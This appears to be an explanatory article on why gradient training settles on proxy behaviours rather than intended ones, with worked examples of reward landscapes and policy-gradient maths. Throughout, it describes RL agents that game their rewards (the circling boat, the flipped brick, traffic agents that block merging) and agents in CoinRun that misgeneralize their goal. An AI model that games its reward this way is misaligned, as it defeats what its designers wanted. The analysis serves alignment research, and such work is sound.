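# Narrow intended optima and easier proxy optima in gradient-based training

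## Training as a search for high reward

Designers train a machine-learning system by choosing a numerical score they can compute, such as the points in a video game or the share of tests that a piece of software passes, and using an algorithm to adjust the system to raise the score. The score usually stands in for something the designers care about but cannot measure directly. Training sometimes produces a behaviour that earns a good score but is not the one the designers wanted, and researchers call such a behaviour a proxy.

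In some cases the proxy is the best way to earn the score, but in others training produces the proxy even though the wanted behaviour would have earned more. A common geometric explanation of this odder outcome treats training as a walk uphill on a landscape whose height is the score. The wanted behaviour sits on a tall, thin peak and the proxies sit on lower, broader hills, so an algorithm that only steps uphill from its current position will usually finish on a lower hill. This explanation combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

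### Policies, parameters and expected reward

A policy is the system's rule for choosing outputs or actions. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A list of numbers called the parameters, usually written θ, determines the policy. A large language model has billions of parameters.

The intended reward would rank behaviours as the designers want, but it is usually unavailable during training. Training instead uses a proxy reward, written R below. The intended behaviour is what the designers want the system to do, for the reasons they want it done. A proxy behaviour is any other behaviour that earns proxy reward.

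For a single prompt, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y, and π(y) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to y. J is the average reward that the policy would earn over a very large number of attempts. In a task with many steps, such as a video game, R adds up the rewards collected along the way. The reward landscape is J as a function of θ. Every statement about height in the geometric explanation is a statement about J, and therefore about the proxy reward.

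The gradient, ∇J, is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. Gradient ascent repeats one update, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Nobody can compute ∇J exactly for a language model, because the sum covers every possible response. The way round this is a line of calculus. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y),

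and the right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the policy itself. One can therefore sample a few outputs, compute R(y) ∇log π(y) for each, and step in the average direction. This is stochastic gradient ascent, and for rewards it goes by the name of policy gradient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as working out which parameters contributed to an action and whether to make that action more or less likely. Practitioners usually replace R(y) by the advantage, which is the output's reward minus the policy's current average. Subtracting a fixed number leaves the expected direction unchanged and can make the estimate less noisy.

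When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, J is the probability p of a correct answer. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no version of policy gradient will make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer to begin with. Training becomes difficult well before p reaches zero. For a policy with one parameter θ and p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the slope of J is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.001 when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

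Davis and Recht also show that popular algorithms maximise different functions of p. Fine-tuning on only the correct answers maximises approximately log p, while GRPO, a widely used method for training language models to reason, maximises approximately the arcsine of √p. For a single question, these functions all peak when all probability is on correct answers, but their slopes differ a good deal, so how flat the objective is depends on the algorithm as well as the task. At p = 0.001, for example, an idealised GRPO raises the slope in the one-parameter policy from 0.001 to about 0.03.

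Supervised learning fits the same picture, because lowering a loss is the same as raising its negative. The designers supply correct outputs, and the loss is typically the sum of −log π(y) over these examples. The update for one example is ∇log π(y), the same quantity as before, but its weight is always 1 and y comes from a dataset instead of the model.

The reversal holds only for the score used in training. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) examines behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns by supervised imitation of an expert's recorded actions. The imitation loss was nearly linear around the trained policies, but the reward they earned when run was extremely sensitive to the parameters, and good and bad policies lay very close together. A smooth loss is therefore not evidence that the reward is smooth over the same parameters.

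### Peaks, saddles, plateaus and basins

A local optimum is a point from which no small change of parameters raises the reward. The gradient is also zero at a saddle, but the reward rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass. A plateau is a region where the gradient is so small that training barely changes the parameters, though improvement is possible. The basin of attraction of an optimum is the set of starting points from which gradient ascent ends there, and the boundary between two basins is called a watershed.

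Most of these features turn up in real landscapes. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plots the reward around trained agents in 27 standard test environments, mostly simulated robots and Atari games. The plot for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, has a large plateau at its top. The plot for the Atari game Private Eye has a wide region of zero reward around the trained agent and a much higher maximum far away. In three other games with rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture, the plots show that the agent missed maxima near its final policy during training. So gradient-based training does miss policies with higher reward, at least in games where reward is rare.

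An algorithm that works from samples has only a noisy estimate of the reward landscape. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), the landscape for a simulated walking robot looked fairly smooth when estimated from many samples, but jagged when estimated from the smaller number normally used in training.

### Two peaks on a line

A policy with a single parameter x is enough to show the geometric explanation at work. Let the proxy peak have height 0.8, centre 0 and Gaussian width 2, and let the intended peak have height 1, centre 6 and width 0.3. A Gaussian of width w falls off with distance d as exp(−d²/2w²), so

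J(x) = 0.8 exp(−x²/8) + exp(−(x − 6)²/0.18).

The watershed is the point between the peaks where the slope is zero. The slope is

J′(x) = −0.2x exp(−x²/8) + ((6 − x)/0.09) exp(−(x − 6)²/0.18).

At x = 5, the proxy peak contributes −0.0439 to the slope and the intended peak contributes +0.0430. These almost cancel, and the slope reaches exactly zero slightly above x = 5. Starting points below that crossing climb to the proxy peak, where the reward is 0.8, and those above it climb to the intended peak, where the reward is 1. If starting points are spread evenly from −6 to 6, about 11 in 12 reach the proxy and one in 12 reaches the intended behaviour. The intended peak has almost no effect on the slope except at nearby points. At x = 4, only two units from the peak, it adds about five billionths to the slope, compared with −0.108 from the proxy.

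Widening the base of the intended peak enlarges its basin, even if the tip stays as thin as before. If the peak is the sum of a tip of height 0.7 and width 0.3 and a base of height 0.3 and width 2, both centred on 6, its total height is still 1. The watershed moves to about 4.2, and the share of starts that reach the intended behaviour rises from 8% to about 15%. At the new watershed the tip contributes less than a millionth to the slope, so almost all of the peak's slope there comes from the base. Measuring a peak's width at its summit may therefore reveal very little about how many starting points lead to it.

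A large basin does not guarantee that training will reach the peak either. With the proxy peak removed and the single thin peak of height 1 restored, every starting point is in the intended behaviour's basin, because the slope points towards 6 everywhere. But most of that basin is a plateau. At x = 0 the slope is about 10⁻⁸⁵, which is too small for any actual training run to make progress.

The 11-in-12 figure also depends on starting points being spread evenly. If training always began between 5 and 6, every run would reach the intended peak on the original landscape. A pretrained language model does not start from a random point, so its starting position matters at least as much as the overall shape of the landscape.

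### From one dimension to billions

A one-dimensional picture can mislead about spaces with billions of dimensions. On a line, the only way from one peak to another is through the valley between them. In a plane, a ridge may lead around the valley, and each further dimension adds possible routes. A flat point is a local optimum only if the reward curves downward in every direction. If each of 20 directions had an independent 50% chance of curving downward, about one flat point in a million would qualify, and nearly all the rest would be saddles. Real directions are not independent, so this figure is not a realistic estimate, but a local optimum along one line may well be a saddle in the full space.

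Extra dimensions also make thin peaks much harder to hit. The proxy peak in the example is 6.7 times as wide as the intended one. If the ratio were the same in each of ten dimensions, the region around the proxy peak would be about 170 million times larger than the region around the intended one. Only experiments can show which effect dominates in a neural network.

Plots of real landscapes have some of the same problem, since they can show only a slice. Sullivan and colleagues got a broad view of the surroundings by plotting reward along random directions. Along the policy gradient, they often found cliffs, where reward held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) offers a reason: the gradient, unlike a random direction, tends to lie in directions of high curvature. Sullivan and colleagues also warn that any maximum looks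 like a cliff at a large enough scale and like a plateau at a small enough one. A claim that a behaviour sits on a narrow peak should therefore specify the direction and the unit of distance.

### Three failures that look alike

Three established terms cover behaviour that scores well and is not what the designers wanted.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a robot arm flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute it to the designers' specification of the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

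In shortcut learning, a model learns a rule that works on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that told stars from moons by their position in the image, because position predicted shape in every training image.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a capable system pursues a wrong goal that matched the right one during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from specification gaming because it can arise even when the reward is correct throughout.

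The geometric explanation fits some of these failures better than others, because it requires a proxy that scores lower than the intended behaviour. In the star-and-moon task, the two rules tie on the training data. The proxy and the intended behaviour also tie in the best-known case of goal misgeneralization, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). An agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right scored as well as fetching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

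Langosco and colleagues also broke such ties by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, which greatly improved the result. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese. One agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner, and others trained with it somewhere in a region around that corner. These other agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, although location no longer identified the cheese exactly. The maze comes closer to the situation that the geometric explanation describes, though the experiment did not measure how much reward the agents lost by relying on the proxy.

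### The explanation as four claims

Stated in full, the explanation makes four claims:

1. Under the reward that training uses, the intended behaviour scores higher than the proxy.
2. The intended behaviour is narrow, in that few parameter settings produce it, or improbable, in that the starting policy rarely produces it.
3. Gradient-based training reaches a proxy before it reaches the intended behaviour.
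4. Training then stays at the proxy.

In the two-peak example, the chosen numbers make the claims about height and width true, and the claims about arrival and staying hold for 11 in 12 starting points if the steps are small and free of noise. For a real system, each claim needs its own evidence. If the claim about height is false, even a perfect optimiser would learn the proxy, so the reward is enough to explain the result without the shape of the landscape.

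The claim that intended optima are narrow combines rarity under the starting policy with sensitivity to parameter changes, but the first does not imply the second. A response that is very rare at the start may survive large parameter changes once training has made it common. The usual argument for narrowness is informal. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, reasons that a simple goal constrains fewer parameters than a complex one. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to find the surface. The post presents this as a guess and suggests experiments that had not been run. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much of the parameter space each solution occupies.

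Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective because proxies may use simpler features or supply reward more often. According to Geirhos and colleagues, how easy a solution is to learn depends on the combination of architecture, training data, loss and optimiser, not on the task alone. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have used the location shortcut that the plainer network learned for telling stars from moons.

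Whether training stays where it settles is the least certain of the four. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports the claim with a theorem that attraction to mediocre outputs can stall policy gradient for an arbitrarily long time. Another forum post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, adds that features a network learns early can block later ones. But even a long stall may end, and *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a reason to expect escapes, since the learning rate acts like a temperature and larger values let the policy scatter across obstacles in the landscape.

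Shah and colleagues observed both outcomes in a small simulated world where an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent first learned to chop indiscriminately and cleared nearly everything. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave enough trees for the rest to regrow. In other runs, they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, so that a cleared world stayed bare. There, the agent cut down every tree and received no further reward from which to learn a better strategy.

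## Whether the intended behaviour scores highest

The geometric explanation requires the intended behaviour to score higher than the proxy, and several of the best-known failures do not meet that condition. When training produces a proxy behaviour, there are three possibilities:

- Case A: the proxy earns more training reward than the intended behaviour.
- Case B: the two earn the same.
- Case C: the intended behaviour earns more, but training ends at the proxy anyway.

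Only in case C did the search miss a high peak. In case A the search succeeded, and a better optimiser would learn the proxy more reliably. In case B the reward doesn't favour either behaviour, so the result depends on something else, such as which one the network learns more easily.

Researchers have to compare competent versions of both behaviours on the training tasks, under the training reward, because a clumsy attempt at the intended behaviour may score below a polished proxy in any of the three cases. The best evidence for case C is therefore an actual policy that does what the designers wanted and scores higher than the proxy. Researchers can sometimes produce such a policy by training from a different starting point.

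### The boat that went in circles

The boat-racing video game CoastRunners is a much-cited example of specification gaming. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent on this score, assuming the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It did this while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

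The boat is an example of case A because, according to OpenAI, circling earned more points than can be earned by completing the course in the normal way. The agent also scored on average 20% higher than human players, but that comparison is not enough to classify the example, because people who play to win a race are not trying to maximise points.

### Why circling can pay

Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. A robot rewarded only for finishing a task may never reach the end by chance, so designers also reward it for steps along the way. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, although in OpenAI's account hitting the targets was simply how players earned points.

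Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give another example, in which an agent has to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. If the designers add a reward for balancing, the accumulated balancing rewards may outweigh the reward for arriving. The highest-scoring policy may then be to ride in circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s that is usually higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

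F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A route through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ earns a total shaping reward of

F(s₀,s₁) + γF(s₁,s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹F(sₙ₋₁,sₙ) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

If the route is a loop, then sₙ = s₀, and without discounting (γ = 1) the total is zero. With discounting, one lap adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which may be nonzero. But over a whole run, discounted shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the score of every agent that starts at s₀, including one that circles forever, provided that the potentials are bounded and the designer sets Φ to zero when an episode ends. Because this kind of shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount, it cannot move circling above finishing.

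A flat bonus offers no such protection. Suppose a course has four checkpoints and the potential is the number of the last checkpoint passed. Without discounting, going from the first checkpoint to the fourth earns +1 three times, and going from the fourth back to the first earns −3, so a lap earns nothing. With a flat bonus of 1 per checkpoint, each lap earns 4, so the agent can keep adding reward by repeating laps.

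Whether the flat bonus makes circling the best policy depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the agent passes one checkpoint per step. At the fourth, it can cross the finishing line, which pays an extra 10 and ends the race, or turn back towards the first. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth about 13.6 and circling for ever is worth 100. With γ = 0.9, finishing is worth about 10.7 and circling is worth 10. An agent that circled would therefore be an example of case A with γ = 0.99 and of case C with γ = 0.9.

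The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only the order of the policies' scores. Training can still miss the policy at the top.

### The flipped brick and the held brick

It is harder to tell whether the intended behaviour scored highest for the robot arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The final version of their reward gave 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table and 1.00 for stacking it.

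Popov and colleagues encountered the flip while designing these components. The agent collected the grasping reward by turning the brick over, because the calculation used the wrong reference point on the brick. At 0.25 per step, the agent could earn at most 37.5 in an episode by flipping the brick, whereas policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100. On these numbers, the flip is an example of case C. But Popov and colleagues do not give the values they were using when the flip appeared, or say whether the reward then included a component for stacking.

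Krakovna and colleagues describe a simpler reward, the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning a brick upside down on the table raises its bottom face by about one brick's height, as stacking it on another brick of the same size would, but flipping is quicker. If this height had been the whole reward, the flip would be an example of case A. The original paper refers to a grasping reward within a larger scheme, which makes case C more likely but not certain.

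The same experiments contain a clearer example of case C. Popov and colleagues compared several reward functions, training ten agents in each condition. Agents rewarded only for stacking made no progress. With an added bonus for grasping, they slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for approaching the brick made them learn to grasp much sooner, but they still learned only to grasp. When both bricks started on the table, agents solved the full task only if they were also rewarded for moving the held brick towards the other one.

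The researchers then kept the reward functions and changed where episodes began. When some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper, some agents learned the full task with only the grasping bonus and the stacking reward. When episodes started at random points along the path of a previously trained policy, the stacking reward alone was enough, and every agent learned a robust policy within a million steps. So a higher-scoring policy existed under the same rewards with which agents had earlier learned only to hold a brick or had done nothing useful.

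This supports the explanation's claim about probability, since an untrained arm almost never stacks two bricks by accident, but it is not evidence that stacking policies occupy a thin region of parameter space.

Popov and colleagues also saw agents avoid stacking because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. As a rough illustration, suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left. Holding on earns 25. Lowering the brick into place takes 10 steps, which earn nothing, after which a successful stack earns 90 and a failed one earns nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is 90p, which is more than 25 only if p is above about 28%. Below that, trying to stack lowers the expected reward, so training pushes the arm towards holding on, even though a skilled stacker would earn 3.6 times as much.

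A potential-based version of the grasping bonus would remove this trap. The arm would earn 0.25 once for lifting the brick and lose 0.25 once when the brick came down or the episode ended. Holding on would earn nothing extra, and any chance of a successful stack would make an attempt worthwhile. Shaping can therefore determine both which policy scores highest and whether training gets stuck. Partial credit for incomplete answers can create a similar trap in language-model training.

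Holding the brick is more an unfinished task than a wrong goal, so this example is milder than most failures the geometric explanation is supposed to cover. But it does show that training can converge on behaviour that earns less than half of the available reward.

### Ties in CoinRun

The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin is an example of case B. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original game, in which the coin is the only source of reward and a level ends when the agent collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, collecting the coin gave a reward of 10. Both behaviours earned that reward on the training levels, so no amount of extra optimisation on those levels would have favoured one over the other.

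An agent's scores on levels with the coin elsewhere show how completely it relied on the proxy, but not which behaviour scored higher in training. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was visible behind it.

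A tie may also involve more than two rules. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent that had learned to seek the wall should have stopped there, but theirs kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The network that estimated future reward during training gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. So the policy and this network had learned different proxies, both of which fit the training levels.

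In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Seeking the colour and seeking the shape would have earned the same reward in training, so something else in the learning process must have biased the agent toward colour.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels led to an improvement, which gives an idea of how small a difference in height can matter. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 59% of such levels, as in the 2023 experiment, it misses it in about 41%. Its average loss is then 0.02 × 0.41 × 10, or about 0.08 points out of 10. This figure is rough because it combines two separate experiments, but an advantage of less than 1% may be enough to steer training towards the intended behaviour. Shah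 and colleagues likewise found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

These results suggest that training doesn't always get stuck on a learned proxy. In CoinRun, training produced the intended behaviour fairly easily once that behaviour scored higher, though the location proxy in the cheese maze was harder to remove.

Near ties are harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests, where opening a chest earned a reward and used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was close to the best strategy. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Coding environments are similarly hard to classify, because a program that passes the tests without solving the problem earns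 the same reward as one that solves it, so which approach scores higher depends on how often each one works.

### When a proxy reward is hackable

The three cases compare two particular behaviours. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), ask more generally whether raising the proxy reward can ever lower the intended reward. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected intended reward. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

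J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy score and makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy (1 to 0) but lower under the intended reward (1 to 2). If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, no such reversal occurs among the eight possible combinations of cleaned rooms.

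The reversal comes back if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom 90% of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy reward and 1.9 under the intended reward. The attic-only policy therefore scores higher under the proxy reward, although the other policy is better for the owner.

The main theorem extends this result to every environment with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means that some policy in the set stays in it after any small enough change to its action probabilities. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums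 increase in different directions, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not help, because this set also contains an open region. But a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward, provided at least two of the policies behave differently.

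Skalse and colleagues treat optimisation as a search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward but need not reach an optimum. They make no assumption about the path it takes, and ask only whether some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the intended reward. Their theorem therefore does not distinguish between the three cases. Suppose the intended behaviour earns 10 under both rewards, a proxy behaviour earns 8 under the proxy reward and 1 under the intended reward, and the starting policy earns 5 under the proxy reward and 6 under the intended reward. Moving from the starting policy to the proxy behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended reward, so the rewards are hackable even though the intended behaviour is the best policy under both. If training stopped at the proxy behaviour, that would be case C.

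An unhackable proxy can still lead to a disappointing result. The robot that earns reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom gets a reward of 2 whether or not it also cleans the kitchen, a tie of the kind in case B. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Their definition counts every reversal, including those that involve behaviour that is very unlikely to arise in training. Their example is an agent that would have to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

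### When the exploit is the harder peak

If a proxy outscores the intended behaviour, better optimisation should make the outcome worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments, where agents controlled some of the cars on a road, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. They built nine faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on them and scored the agents on what they called the true reward, which corresponds to the intended reward here. Their main measure of capability was network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

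| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell? | Abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
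| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine settings, the more capable agents got lower true reward, and in four of these the drop came with an abrupt change in behaviour. The researchers sampled 30 episodes from each trained agent they checked and found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most settings, including some where reward hacking occurred. A weak correlation therefore did not usually explain the drop.

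The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The designers want short commuting times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge by slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down. But the average commute became much longer because of the people stuck on the slip road.

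Merging, the intended behaviour, earned less reward than the exploit but was easier to reach, and only larger networks found the exploit. This is the reverse of the usual case. An engineer who tested only small networks would have seen merging and might have concluded that the reward was sound.

Varying network size is an imperfect way to study a landscape, however, because a larger network has different parameters and therefore a different landscape, and the small networks may have been unable to represent the exploit at all. Pan and colleagues partly addressed this by varying other factors. When they let a traffic agent of fixed size choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell.

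Longer training is a more direct test, because the network and the reward stay the same. With the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. Larger networks had not caused this drop with the same proxy. At least in that game, the agent behaved better partway through training than it did later, when its proxy score was higher.

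The researchers built all nine proxies to be faulty rather than sampling them from the rewards that engineers use, so the five failures in nine do not indicate how common case A is in practice. The experiments do show that a proxy behaviour can be harder to find than the intended one, and that stopping training early or using a weaker model can hide the proxy behaviour.

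## How starting probabilities draw policy gradient to second-best behaviour

The robot arm that held on to its brick earned less than half of the reward it could have. Policy gradient can also lead to second-best behaviour in a single-step task without noise, as long as that behaviour is much more common than the best one when training begins. Policy gradient weights each output by how often the policy produces it, so the probability of a common output with a good reward can grow much faster than that of a rare output with a better one.

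### Probability times advantage

Suppose a policy chooses from a fixed list of outputs and has one parameter, called a logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_z),

where the sum runs over all outputs z. Researchers call such a policy tabular, because its parameters form a table with a separate entry for each output. Raising θ_y by a small amount raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other π(z) at the rate π(z)π(y). The slope of the expected reward J is therefore

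∂J/∂θ_y = π(y)R(y) − π(y) Σ π(z)R(z) = π(y)(R(y) − J).

The term in brackets is the advantage of y. Each logit grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, so if one output has twice the advantage of another but a hundredth of its probability, its logit grows at a fiftieth of the speed. This is true even when the algorithm computes the gradient exactly over all outputs, so failure to sample rare outputs is not the only cause of the problem.

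In this example, a policy chooses among 901 outputs. The best has reward 1 and probability 0.001, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.1, and 899 bad ones have reward −1 and probability 0.001 each. The average reward is 0.001 + 0.08 − 0.899 = −0.818. The table gives the rates at the start of training. One unit of time corresponds to one step with a learning rate of 1.

| Output | Advantage | Logit growth per unit | Change in probability per unit |
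|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.818 | 0.0018 | −1.4% |
| Mediocre | 1.618 | 0.1618 | +14.6% |
| Each bad output | −0.182 | −0.0002 | −1.6% |

The mediocre output's logit grows about 89 times as fast as the best one's. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the best output becomes less likely even though it has the largest advantage, and it declines almost as fast as the bad outputs.

Meanwhile the average reward rises steadily, so the learning curve looks healthy. The mediocre output's probability passes 50% after about 7 units and 99% after about 67. By then the best output's probability has dropped from one in 1,000 to about one in 90,000.

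Training leads to the mediocre output because of where it starts, not because that optimum is wider or simpler. In a tabular policy, swapping two logits swaps the probabilities of their outputs, so the set of parameters that makes the best output almost certain has exactly the same shape and size as the set that makes the mediocre one almost certain.

### Why bad outputs deepen the trap

Once the mediocre output has nearly all the probability, its advantage depends on what else the policy still produces. Let p be the probability of the best output and q the combined probability of the bad ones. The average reward is then about 0.8 + 0.2p − 1.8q, which gives the mediocre output an advantage of about 1.8q − 0.2p. The best output's logit grows at about 0.2p. It catches up with the mediocre one only if

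0.2p > 1.8q − 0.2p, or p > 4.5q.

The bad outputs pull the average below 0.8, so the mediocre output is better than average. In the example, p starts at q/899, so the ratio of p to q has to grow about 4,000-fold before the best output begins to recover. This growth is extremely slow because the logits of the best and bad outputs each move in proportion to that output's own tiny probability. Integrating the equations gives a wait of more than 10⁸⁰⁰ units of time.

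The wait depends heavily on how the total probability of bad outputs is divided among them. If a single bad output held all of it, the best output would begin to recover after a few hundred thousand units. A language model can produce an enormous number of bad responses, but its parameters affect many responses at once, so penalising one can suppress others. The figure of 10⁸⁰⁰ comes from the tabular model and is not an estimate for any real system.

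A proxy that scores almost as well as the intended behaviour can be harder to leave than a clearly inferior one. If the second-best output earned a reward of 0.98 instead of 0.8, the best output would need p > 49.5q before it could catch up.

### A plateau with guaranteed escape

The policy in this example never reaches a local optimum. The slope of the reward along the best output's logit is π(best)(1 − J), which is above zero for any finite parameters, so a small change can always raise the reward. Giving the mediocre output a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite logit, and the reward is nearly flat for policies close to that limit.

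Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, gave the first proof that exact policy gradient on a tabular softmax policy eventually converges to the best policy, without saying how long this takes. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a rate. For a single choice among outputs, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, the shortfall from the maximum reward after t steps is at most

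1/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best output has at any point during training. If that probability falls to one in 100,000, the formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after 10¹¹ steps.

In one experiment, a policy chose among three outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Two runs used the same rewards and algorithm, and in both the worst output started with a probability of 94%. When the best output started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal within 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, training first moved towards the second-best output and needed more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

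Mei and colleagues also prove that if all outputs start with equal probability, the best output's probability rises from the first step. When the probabilities are equal, the outputs' updates differ only because their advantages differ, and the best output has the largest advantage. A pretrained language model starts with very unequal probabilities, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, a follow-up from the same year, Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that the delay is unavoidable for some starting policies. For any learning rate up to 1, some starting policies need at least C/(Δ·π(best)) steps to escape, where C is a positive constant, π(best) is the best output's starting probability and Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up. In experiments with six outputs, random rewards and random starts, some runs plateaued for as long as 30,000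 steps and could not be distinguished until then from runs stuck near a true local optimum. They converged when the researchers let them continue, but took orders of magnitude longer than the others.

The same paper has evidence from neural networks, where outputs share parameters. In a small grid world with four rooms, one goal gave a reward of 1.0 and four lesser goals gave 0.7, and an agent could collect a reward again by stepping off the goal and back on. Ordinary policy gradient often stalled because of the lesser goals, even with exact gradients. In another test, a network learned to classify handwritten digits from sampled batches of images. Its starting probabilities were nearly equal, but training still went through plateaus, so nearly equal starting probabilities do not rule out a stall in a network.

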